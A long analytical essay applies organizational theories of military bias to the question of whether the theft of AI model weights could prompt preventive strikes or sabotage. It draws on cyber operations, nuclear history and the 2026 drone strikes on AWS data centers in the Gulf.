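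In *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, Ciaran Martin contrasts Volt Typhoon with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, which penetrated American telephone networks. He attributes Salt Typhoon to an intelligence service that wanted to eavesdrop, and Volt Typhoon to a PLA cyber unit that wanted the ability to cause disruption. Russian operations show a similar split. American officials blamed the SVR for the 2020 SolarWinds operation, which used a software update to spy on government agencies and companies. American prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, which is part of the armed forces, over the Ukrainian blackouts and NotPetya, a 2017 attack that reportedly did more than $10 billion in damage.

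In both countries, the civilian service apparently collected intelligence while the military one attacked or prepared to attack. This is the best evidence that Sagan's distinction between soldiers and other officials carries over to hackers. For China, the evidence could be partly circular, because analysts may attribute an operation to the army when it looks like preparation for war. EuRepoC's *Advanced Persistent Threat Profile VoltFlax Typhoon* (2024) found no public information about how Volt Typhoon is organized. Orders could also explain the pattern, since governments assign wartime attacks to soldiers regardless of what the soldiers prefer.

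But civilian intelligence agencies do commit sabotage. Stuxnet, malicious code that researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it. Buchanan and Cunningham note that it depended on months, if not years, of spying inside Iranian networks, and that the resulting code was useful almost only against Iran. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced.

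Stuxnet was preventive, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and was not about to attack anyone. But choosing sabotage doesn't require a military bias. The careful adviser in the earlier example put the chance of war at 0.2 and the losses from it at 100. That adviser would reject an open strike with losses of 65 even if it were certain to work, but would accept a covert attack with losses of 5 if it had more than a 25 percent chance of removing the danger.

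Sabotage can also replace a war or help prepare for one. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials had brought Israel into the Stuxnet operation partly to dissuade it from bombing Iran. In June 2025, Mossad agents used drones hidden inside Iran to attack air defenses as Israeli aircraft began a bombing campaign. The White House's 2026 cyber strategy lists support for American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites among past successes, according to MP-IDSA's *Beyond Defence*.

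There is much less evidence that intelligence agencies press for preventive war than that militaries do. Mossad's chiefs opposed bombing Iraq in 1981 and Iran around 2010. The clearest case of intelligence officials favoring preventive war is the 1945 recommendation of a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, but it came from the Joint Chiefs' own intelligence committee. Intelligence chiefs' advice in China, Russia and North Korea is almost entirely secret.

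### Has hacking led to war?

So far, cyber operations have seldom led to a wider conflict. Buchanan and Cunningham report that studies using historical data, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. One explanation is that most attacks do too little damage to justify a war. War on the Rocks adds that governments may fear retaliation and have had time to learn one another's limits.

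Severe cyberattacks remain uncommon. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026), a review focused on Europe, counted 11 operations at its two highest levels of intensity in 2025, down from 18 in 2024. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that attackers were more restrained, because defenders stopped a severe attack on Poland's power grid before it could do damage at those levels.

These findings come mostly from calm periods. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. Healey and Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), argue that cyber operations relieve pressure in quiet times by giving leaders a less threatening option than bombs. In an acute crisis, the same operations could make war more likely because there is more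 room for provocation and misreading and less time to correct mistakes.

Other researchers think that cyber operations can help leaders back down even in a crisis. A critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses objects that this claim is extrapolated from studies that were not designed to test it. Neither view will have much direct evidence until a serious crisis occurs between two capable cyber powers.

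The record of restraint also shows what governments did, which may differ from what their agencies wanted. Some American generals favored preventive war in the 1950s, but no war resulted because two presidents refused them. Historians know this from declassified files, but the comparable PLA and GRU files are closed.

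## Does weight theft give either side a reason to attack?

After a theft of model weights, the country that lost them might attack before the thief has made much use of the model, or the thief might attack before the other country trains a better model and pulls ahead again. Researchers have written a good deal about preventive attack over AI, but mostly about countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. They seldom focus on theft, so most of what follows about it is inference from their arguments.

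### The country that lost the weights

The danger of preventive war that Sagan describes comes first from the established power, because it can attack while its rival is still weak. After a theft of weights, the established power is the victim, which would most likely be the United States. The victim's armed forces and intelligence agencies therefore matter as much as the agency that runs the stolen copy.

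The nearest precedent is the first Soviet atomic bomb. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave Moscow the American plutonium design, and the device the Soviets tested in August 1949 copied it closely. The United States did not attack, but Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, when there was no longer a nuclear monopoly to protect. The Soviets also needed years to build the reactors and factories that turned the design into a weapon. An agency that already had enough chips could use stolen weights much sooner.

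In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios to study how fear of a rival's AGI could lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent a rival's. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same ranking for preventive attacks, which include strikes short of war.

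The study's framework has four variables, which Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes. They fit the inequality used earlier, S + P < r · q · L, almost exactly:

- The expected shift in the balance of power affects L, the loss from a later war.
- The effectiveness of the possible attacks is r, the chance that a strike removes the danger.
- The costs of those attacks are S, the military losses, and P, the political and postwar burdens.
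- The perceived inevitability of conflict is q, the chance of a later war.

The fourth variable is slightly broader than q because it includes the chance that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting. An officer who thought war unlikely could therefore still favor a strike for fear of blackmail.

A monopolist would be more willing to attack than a country that is behind, plausibly because the monopolist has already seen the technology work and may have a military advantage from it. The country that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast.

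That suggests an attack by the victim of a theft is more of a worry than one by the thief, but the theft also changes what an attack could achieve. Before the theft, the leading country can preserve its monopoly with better security. Afterward, it would have to restore the monopoly by finding every copy or making the copies useless. The most dangerous time may be between the theft and the thief's first large-scale use of the model. The leader has then lost its monopoly on the weights but may still be the only country able to run them at scale, and an attack on the thief's chips could keep it that way.

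In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security describes four successive phases of competition between two countries: both pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it, and both have it. A theft could move them from the third phase to the fourth in a day. Stokes cautions that the phases may blur together, because AGI might not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can observe.

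Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could justify a war over the other's AI progress, partly because intelligence about that progress is unreliable and partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A detected theft could provide that threshold because it happens at a particular time. The victim would also know what the stolen model can do, because its own developers built it, but would not know where the copies were or what the thief had added to them.

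Some American analysts already want the government to plan for a strike. Stokes recommends that officials rehearse a scenario in which China is approaching AGI, to work out when and how they might intervene. He also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, so he treats attack and theft as two responses to the same problem. According to a South China Morning Post article quoted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures, including strikes on Chinese data centers.

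It makes sense for a government to work out before a crisis what would justify a strike, but Sagan's argument is a reason to care who does this work. If only the Pentagon and the NSA do it, they may analyze the targets thoroughly but hardly consider the aftermath. In 1954 the State Department could object to Project Control, the Air War College's plan for coercing the Soviet Union, because State Department officials had seen the plan.

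Officials who believe in a decisive AI lead may be the least willing to wait for such objections. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual process. In terms of the inequality, a belief that raises L can also lead officials to bypass the people who would have counted P.

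Most people who have publicly discussed strikes over AI are civilians, as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were in the 1940s. We can infer little from this about what officers would advise after a theft, because military advice on this would be secret.

### The thief

A stolen copy loses value as the leader keeps training, so a state that cannot improve its copy is in its best position soon after the theft. An officer who thought war was coming anyway would want to fight it then. General Twining used much the same reasoning in 1953 when he warned of a "time of decision."

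In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at RAND, finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race would feel the same strategic desperation that led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. They could attack with missiles, hacking, sabotage or the assassination of researchers, among other means. Mueller adds that threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry might not deter an attack, because a government that is losing the race may gladly sacrifice its weaker program to destroy the stronger one.

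Katzke and Futerman explain how a nuclear-armed country might decide that it could get away with an attack. Neither side wants a nuclear war, so the American response to a limited strike would be uncertain. An adversary might think it could use hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons to destroy enough American AI infrastructure to erase the lead, and still keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman derive this scenario from an assumption common among people who want to race, that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and do not predict an attack themselves.

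A state that has stolen the weights, however, has less need to attack. Katzke and Futerman list both espionage and military intervention as responses that a frightened state could consider justified. They also say that racing carries less risk of war if the adversary believes it can win, and a country with the leader's latest model has more reason to believe that. Espionage could therefore be a substitute for attack, although this is an inference, since Katzke and Futerman only list the two together.

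Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower," content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology. A government with that plan would give priority to espionage and might think a preventive attack counterproductive, because bombing the laboratory would leave no next model to steal.

But this works only while the thief can keep stealing. If the developer discovers the intrusion and ends it, the thief is left with an aging copy it can't replace, so better security could make an attack look more attractive than before. This is still a weak argument against security, because an attack on the United States would remain extremely dangerous, and preventing the theft would also remove any reason the victim might have to strike the thief.

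The two governments' fears partly contradict each other. If the stolen copy is going out of date, the thief has reason to hurry and the victim can wait. The reverse is true if the thief can build quickly on what it took. Both would want to strike soon only if each thought that delay would favor the other.

The two sides could easily disagree in this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what models can do are imprecise. Governments are therefore likely to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. Military advisers who plan for the worst would make the disagreement more dangerous, because the victim's officers would assume that the thief could improve the model, while the thief's officers would assume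 that their own side could not.

Patell and Guest describe a further source of error in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Private companies lead AI development in the United States, but foreign governments may not distinguish a company's strength from the state's. This makes an American lead look more threatening than it is. They cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American power. Mueller raises the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private laboratory, which would make an American lead look less useful to the American military.

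### Would leaders think an AI lead was worth a war?

Estimates of the risk of preventive conflict differ widely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centers. Patell and Guest place them at the high end of the range, and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

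Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would go to war, for several reasons. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's program. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

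The first of these reasons seems weaker than it did a few years ago. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This suggests that he doesn't see AI as science fiction, though slogans are a poor guide to what a president would risk in a war. A theft would also make the threat more concrete, since American officials could see what the stolen model did.

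Theft weakens the last reason too. A country that steals a model, unlike one that trains its own, gives a rival a grievance. A president could then explain a strike more easily to voters and allies, which would lower P. The effect is probably modest, because governments constantly spy on one another and usually respond with indictments, expulsions or sanctions.

Rendall and colleagues do not rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which the United States and China could fight over in any case.

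James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection as Mueller, disputes that AGI would give a country a decisive advantage. He argues that to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the country would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real rival. The country therefore could not be confident in the AI's estimate of the odds, however capable the AI was.

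The threatened country would also have time to build decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon doubts that a perfect missile defense is possible, and even that would not stop a bomb smuggled in by truck or boat. He argues that economic size matters little here, since North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is minuscule beside America's. If Fearon is right, L after a theft is much smaller than the loss of the country, and neither the victim nor a nuclear-armed thief has to attack to survive.

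Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect strategist sometimes loses, because capable enemies adapt and avoid being predictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that the Allies might have seen through. He says an AGI could have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* holds that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, given American nuclear deterrence.

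This is only partly reassuring, because Fearon thinks AGI could help a country seize territory that matters less to its rival than the rival's own survival. For example, China might use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If a stolen model were useful for that, its theft would be a serious loss to the United States even though American nuclear weapons were unaffected. Fearon also thinks leaders are more likely to launch a nuclear first strike out of mutual fear in a crisis than to plan one to exploit a new advantage.

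Leaders might also disagree with Fearon. Mueller thinks their beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that a government might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Weisiger, too, expects military AI to be destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

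Sagan's theory does not clearly imply that officers would accept those claims more quickly than civilians. He expects officers to overestimate q, the chance of war, and to neglect P. The belief that AI will decide the next war concerns L, and services have often been slow to appreciate new technology that competed with their traditional programs, as the US Navy was with submarine-launched missiles. An air force general might think war with China inevitable and still consider a stolen model much less important than a new bomber. Officers in a cyber command, whose work depends on these models, would be less likely to rank the model so low.

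The United States could try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest ask how it could convince them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they see two main difficulties. The United States might break a promise that it would keep today once AI had made it far more powerful, because it would then gain much more by doing so. The people who made the promise might also leave office or change their minds.

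They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would abuse it. A little more confidence may be enough to keep a rival with those doubts from going to war. Reassurance works mainly by lowering q. It would be least effective with advisers who judge a country by its capabilities rather than its intentions, as Samuel Huntington thought military officers do.

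Theft makes it harder for the thief to reassure the victim. One measure Patell and Guest sketch is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that governs a model's behavior. This might calm Chinese fears of an American model, but it would not calm American fears of a stolen copy, because the thief could retrain the copy to ignore the rule. A government that had just stolen the weights would also struggle to get the victim to trust its promises.

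### How much danger would a strike remove?

For a strike over stolen weights, r may be the most important term in the inequality, because an air force can destroy a reactor but not a file that the thief has copied and hidden.

Suppose that a strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying any particular copy, that these chances are independent, and that a single surviving copy leaves the danger in place. Then r is 0.9 against one copy, 0.81 against two, and 0.39 against nine, which the thief can make at almost no cost.

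The biased officer in the earlier example ignored P and put the chance of war at 0.6. When success was certain, that officer favored striking because the military losses of 25 were smaller than the avoided loss of 60. If r is 0.4, the avoided loss falls to 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 24, which is less than 25, so the officer refrains. A leader who counts every cost and puts the chance of war at 0.2 compares 65 with 8, and was far from striking in either case.

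The example's numbers are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the officer's advice. Either an r of 0.42 or a 0.7 chance of war would be enough. But the example shows that copying can restrain an officer without correcting either bias. This officer still ignores the aftermath and expects war, but no longer sees how the attack would succeed. Israeli commanders gave similar advice about Iran in 2010 and changed it once the military prospects improved.

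Destroying the thief's computing hardware could improve those prospects, because the weights are useless without chips to run them on. How much it would raise r depends first on what the victim fears. If the victim fears espionage, a strike would accomplish little. By the earlier estimate, about 16 chips could run a very large model for a team of hackers, and an agency could hide those in an ordinary building. If the victim fears that the thief will run thousands of copies to speed up its own AI research, the thief needs many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide.

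Whether weight theft gives a reason to attack also depends on where the thief's chips are and how quickly the thief can replace them. A strike would do the most lasting damage if the chips were concentrated in a few places and export controls kept the thief from buying more. China would be a poor target by that standard. Mazarr says that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. North Korea has far fewer chips, but its agents could rent computers abroad, and bombing a data center in a third country would create new enemies.

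In one respect, hardware is a better target here than in the nuclear case, because a stolen model becomes outdated. After the Stuxnet sabotage, Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges and could go on to make the same material, and a bomb built later would be no less dangerous. But a stolen model that sits idle for a year while the thief replaces its chips will be a year behind when it runs again. If the victim's lead is growing quickly, a long enough delay could be almost as good as removing the danger. This advantage disappears if the thief can steal the next model too, or has good models of its own.

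The table shows how the biased officer would judge different attacks. All the figures are illustrative.

| Attack | Military losses (S) | Chance of removing the danger (r) | Loss avoided | Officer's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on known copies of the weights | 25 | 0.4 | 24 | Refrain |
| Strike on data centers, limited retaliation | 25 | 0.8 | 48 | Strike |
| Strike on data centers, heavy retaliation | 50 | 0.8 | 48 | Refrain |
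| Covert sabotage of data centers | 5 | 0.2 | 12 | Sabotage |

The second and third rows differ only in how the thief responds. A strike large enough to cripple a country's computing would also hit banks, hospitals and ordinary companies that use the same data centers. A nuclear-armed government might not treat that as a limited attack. So the strikes most likely to remove the danger probably also have the highest S. They would raise P as well, but the biased officer would not count that.

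The thief would face similar problems if it attacked the leader. American developers can also keep copies of their weights and spread their work over many sites. According to Clark, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers so that no small group of sites is vital. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. These measures would lower r for anyone who attacked the industry.

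Covert sabotage is the exception, because the attacker loses so little by trying it. Mueller points out that a low chance of success deters an enemy only if the attempt itself would bring heavy losses. With losses of 5, the biased officer would favor sabotage whenever it had more than about an 8 percent chance of removing the danger, while the careful leader's threshold, as before, is 25 percent. Between those figures the two would disagree, so after weights are stolen, a military bias could have little influence over open war but a good deal over sabotage.

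The careful leader would also have to consider whether the sabotage would stay secret. Mueller thinks threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to escape detection, although attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. If the thief traced the sabotage and retaliated, the losses would no longer be 5.

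## Would a stolen model and its data centers be protected against attack?

If Sagan is right about large organizations, an agency would probably protect the weights of a stolen model but leave its data centers exposed until somebody attacked them. An easy target makes a strike more tempting, though whether anyone would want to attack is a separate question.

Waltz thought that nuclear states would naturally protect their weapons. He argued that no state wants delicate forces and that warheads are small, light and easy to hide or move. He also thought both superpowers had built far more weapons than deterrence required, and blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" at home. Sagan replied that fuzzy thinking could also lead a state to leave its weapons exposed.

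### Why armed forces leave weapons exposed

Sagan gives five reasons to expect this:

- **Money.** Armed forces want more weapons, and concrete shelters or missile-carrying trains use up money that could buy them.
- **Tradition.** Protection often requires new missions and new units, which the established units resist.
- **Plans to strike first.** Officers who expect to attack first, or to launch as soon as they have warning, see little need for weapons that can survive an attack.
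- **Routines.** Standard procedures can reveal what the organization is trying to hide.
- **Late learning.** Organizations seldom review a practice that seems to work, so they discover its weakness when an enemy exploits it.

Budget worries and tradition held back American missiles. Navy leaders feared for their traditional programs, so they wanted the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers, to pay for submarine-launched missiles. Submariners were unenthusiastic too, because they thought submarines were for sinking ships with torpedoes. The Polaris missile's supporters in the navy had to seek backing from the Killian Committee, a group of civilian outsiders.

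The Air Force was just as slow with intercontinental missiles. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay ranked them sixth among its weapons, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. The service funded them properly only after the same committee called for making them a national priority and Pentagon civilians threatened to create a separate agency. This is better evidence that the Air Force resisted new weapons than that it didn't care whether its weapons would survive an attack, since the first American intercontinental missiles stood above ground and were easy to destroy.

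SAC's bomber bases are a more direct example. In the mid-1950s SAC planned to send its bombers in a crisis to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. Its routines dated from the Second World War, when its long-range bomber bases had not faced air attack. But a surprise Soviet strike could reach the overseas bases, and Air Force rules required each base's facilities to be close together to save money on pipelines, roads and utilities. When RAND analysts pointed out the danger, SAC officers resisted, partly because they feared outside interference and embarrassment before Congress. The analysts went around them to senior Air Force leaders, and SAC switched to bases in the United States and refueling in flight.

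The Soviet armed forces gave away secrets through their routines. They put triple fences around their hidden missile silos to protect the warheads from thieves, and they built access roads with wide curves so that trucks could deliver the long missiles. Both features helped American photo analysts find the silos. In the early 1970s, the Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages to a missile-submarine base through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, assuming that no American could reach it. A sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor near the cable. The crew of an American submarine found the cable, tapped it and learned where the Soviet missile submarines would patrol. The Soviets kept using the cable until an American spying for Moscow revealed the tap.

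China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. The officers in charge of its missiles asked for more missiles but did not press for better protection of the ones they had. In 1975 Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's report on deception, and the missile force began camouflaging its missiles and basing them in caves. Sagan acknowledges that technical problems and the Cultural Revolution also caused delays, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to the military.

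In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel. The Egyptian air force parked most of its planes wingtip to wingtip on the runways, where they could take off quickly for a first strike. Egyptian fighters patrolled at dawn, when commanders thought an attack most likely, and landed at 7:30. The Israelis attacked at 7:45, while the Egyptian pilots were having breakfast.

Of these forces, only Egypt's suffered the attack it was unprepared for. Waltz could answer that American bombers and Chinese missiles deterred attack even while they were vulnerable, because no enemy could be sure of destroying them all. Both countries eventually built secure forces, so Sagan's cases show delay more clearly than lasting failure. But delay matters more for a stolen model, because China's sixteen years would be far too long for a copy that may be outdated in one or two.

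### Can the agency copy the weights and keep them secret?

Sagan's argument about money hardly applies to the weights. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Storing the drive requires no new unit and takes no funding from other programs.

But someone could steal any of the copies. The agency would want to keep them from foreign spies, rival services at home and employees who might sell them. The original developer could also learn from a leak who had taken its model.

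The table keeps the earlier assumption that an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. It adds an invented 2 percent chance per year that each copy leaks, also independently.

| Copies | Chance that at least one survives an attack | Chance that none leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 98% |
| 5 | 41% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 82% |
| 20 | 88% | 67% |
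| 40 | 99% | 45% |

With 20 copies, the model would probably survive an attack, but there is a one-in-three chance that a copy leaks within the year.

The conflict is much weaker for backups that nobody uses. An encrypted drive in a vault is harder to steal than a model on a server that employees use every day. If each of the 20 backups had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, there would be a 98 percent chance that none leaked. The agency would still have to protect the decryption key, and keeping more copies of the key would make it less likely to be lost but more likely to leak.

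Copies in daily use are harder to guard. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities for running models that foreign governments want to steal. These would divide the computer system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND says proven technology is enough to build the facilities now.

An agency that had just stolen a model would know why it should guard its own copy against theft. But every secure site needs money and trusted staff, so the agency would probably build only a few, and a few sites are easier to destroy than many. The fences around Soviet missile silos involved a similar trade-off, since they made the warheads harder to steal but the silos easier to find.

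### How exposed is the hardware?

Running one copy of a very large model on the two servers in the earlier estimate would take roughly 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. A thousand such installations would need about 20 megawatts before cooling. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes frontier AI data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts at known addresses, each with tens of thousands of processors in one building.

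Copies of a stolen model that break into networks can run on servers in different cities, but training a new frontier model usually takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, likewise contrasts "training-focused megaprojects" with the more dispersed centers that run models. An agency that only wanted to use what it stole would therefore be harder to attack than one trying to build a successor.

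Much of a data center's essential equipment stands outdoors. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines, and quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole facility offline. A data center needs all its essential parts to operate, whereas the weights survive if a single copy does. If a site needs its chips, power, cooling and network connection, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of surviving an attack, the site has a 41 percent chance of staying in operation. Making the chips indestructible would raise that only to 51 percent.

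Sagan's reasons apply more easily to this hardware than to the weights, although nobody appears to have tested them on an agency running a stolen model. Keeping all the chips at one site is cheaper, as it was for aircraft at the bomber bases, because the chips can share power lines, cooling and guards. Managers whose superiors judged them by what the model produced would probably rather spend money on more chips than on duplicating some of these facilities at other sites.

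Spies and hackers have no experience of stopping missiles, so they would need help from the air defense forces. Those forces have other sites to protect and would want to know why the data centers mattered. An agency that was hiding the theft from the rest of its government might prefer not to ask for their help.

A military cyber force that plans to strike first could be especially careless about protecting the data center. If its commanders expect to seize the initiative at the start of a war, as Chinese military texts recommend, they may not worry much about whether the site survives the first week. An intelligence service expects to keep collecting secrets throughout the war, so it has more reason to protect the site.

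An organization's routines could reveal even a well-protected site. A new electrical substation, rows of chillers and a military fence would look out of place around a building disguised as a warehouse. In the early 1990s, North Korea tried to hide nuclear waste in facilities that closely copied Soviet designs, and American intelligence agencies recognized them at once. Similarly, a contractor that builds commercial data centers would probably use its standard layout for a secret one.

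China has some advantages in protecting data centers from attack. Tencent built one of its data centers in tunnels inside a hill in Guizhou, and since 2022 the government has steered new ones toward hubs that include several inland provinces. Cheap land and electricity explain much of that policy, but distance from the coast also helps protect the data centers.

### What happened in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. AWS also reported damage to a third site, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

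Accounts of the Bahrain strike differ. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the site deliberately, according to Kahn. AWS, as quoted by Fortune (2026), said only that a drone had landed nearby. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike but says it is highly likely that Iran aimed at the two sites in the UAE.

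The strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in the UAE. AWS separates these zones so that a fire or power failure in one should not stop the others. Accidents seldom disable two zones at once, but an enemy can deliberately attack several. The table's assumption that copies fail independently is therefore too optimistic if they are all in one country.

Six months later, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline and data stored only in one of the UAE zones was unrecoverable, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The March drones may not have caused all of the damage in Bahrain. Cruise missiles hit the data center there months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed.

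After Iranian strikes on AWS facilities, most affected customers moved their operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that customers without another copy lost their data permanently. Technology companies routinely keep backups in several places, so a company that ran a stolen model would probably do the same. A spy agency that kept the model at only one secure site could lose it in an attack.

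RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centers it hit, since cloud companies do not publish customer lists and can move work between locations. Those practices would also help an agency hide a stolen model in a commercial data center. But Iran had other plausible reasons to attack, such as scaring off investors and disrupting daily life, so the agency could lose its hardware in an attack that had nothing to do with the model.

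Data center operators had prepared mainly for intruders on the ground, with fences, cameras and controlled entrances. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London who had discussed threats to such infrastructure with senior officials around the world, told Kahn that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way."

The UAE has since reconsidered its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Reuters, citing six people familiar with the project, reported that the war had prompted the change (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the new plan replaces a single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. The government is also considering moving infrastructure underground, according to Warner's *UAE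 infrastructure moves underground* (2026).

This is close to what Sagan would predict. The planners chose one enormous site within range of a hostile neighbor and changed their minds after an attack. But they did so within about six months, before anyone had hit the campus itself, which is faster than Sagan's military cases would suggest. Agencies in other countries could learn from the same attacks without being attacked themselves.

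### Would an agency prepare to ride out an attack?

RAND published Frelinger and Mueller's proposal for the United States, which they call "AGI Rideout". In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching on warning. They want a more resilient AI industry and defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster during the race to AGI, however the race turns out, and to keep the government's options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

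Mazarr suggests similar measures, including hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, hardening it, defending it actively and building in spare capacity.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains why protective measures are hard to adopt. Most of the costs come up front, while the benefit is protection against an attack that may never come. Protecting half the weak points may achieve little, because the attacker can target the other half. Private companies may also resist sacrificing efficiency unless they are convinced of the danger.

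American groups are already pressing for more protection. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that the security of AI infrastructure is falling further behind AI's strategic importance. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the president to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, although the attacks it lists, such as corrupting training data, are mostly digital.

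Mueller describes China's AI effort as more centrally controlled than America's, so Beijing might be able to order protection that Washington has to negotiate. But China's missile force answered to Mao and still didn't have effective camouflage until 1975. A ruler has to learn about a weakness before ordering anyone to fix it. In the American cases, civilian outsiders told people who had the power to act. Few outsiders would know that a stolen model existed, and after Xi's purges a general might hesitate to tell him that the model was badly protected.

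### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Waltz's standard for survivability is low because a few nuclear weapons can do so much damage. A country that loses 90 of its 100 warheads in an attack can still deter with the remaining 10. If an attack destroys 90 percent of an agency's 16,000 chips, the 1,600 left can run about 100 copies of the large model in the earlier example. That may be plenty for espionage, but large-scale research would have only a tenth of its former computing power.

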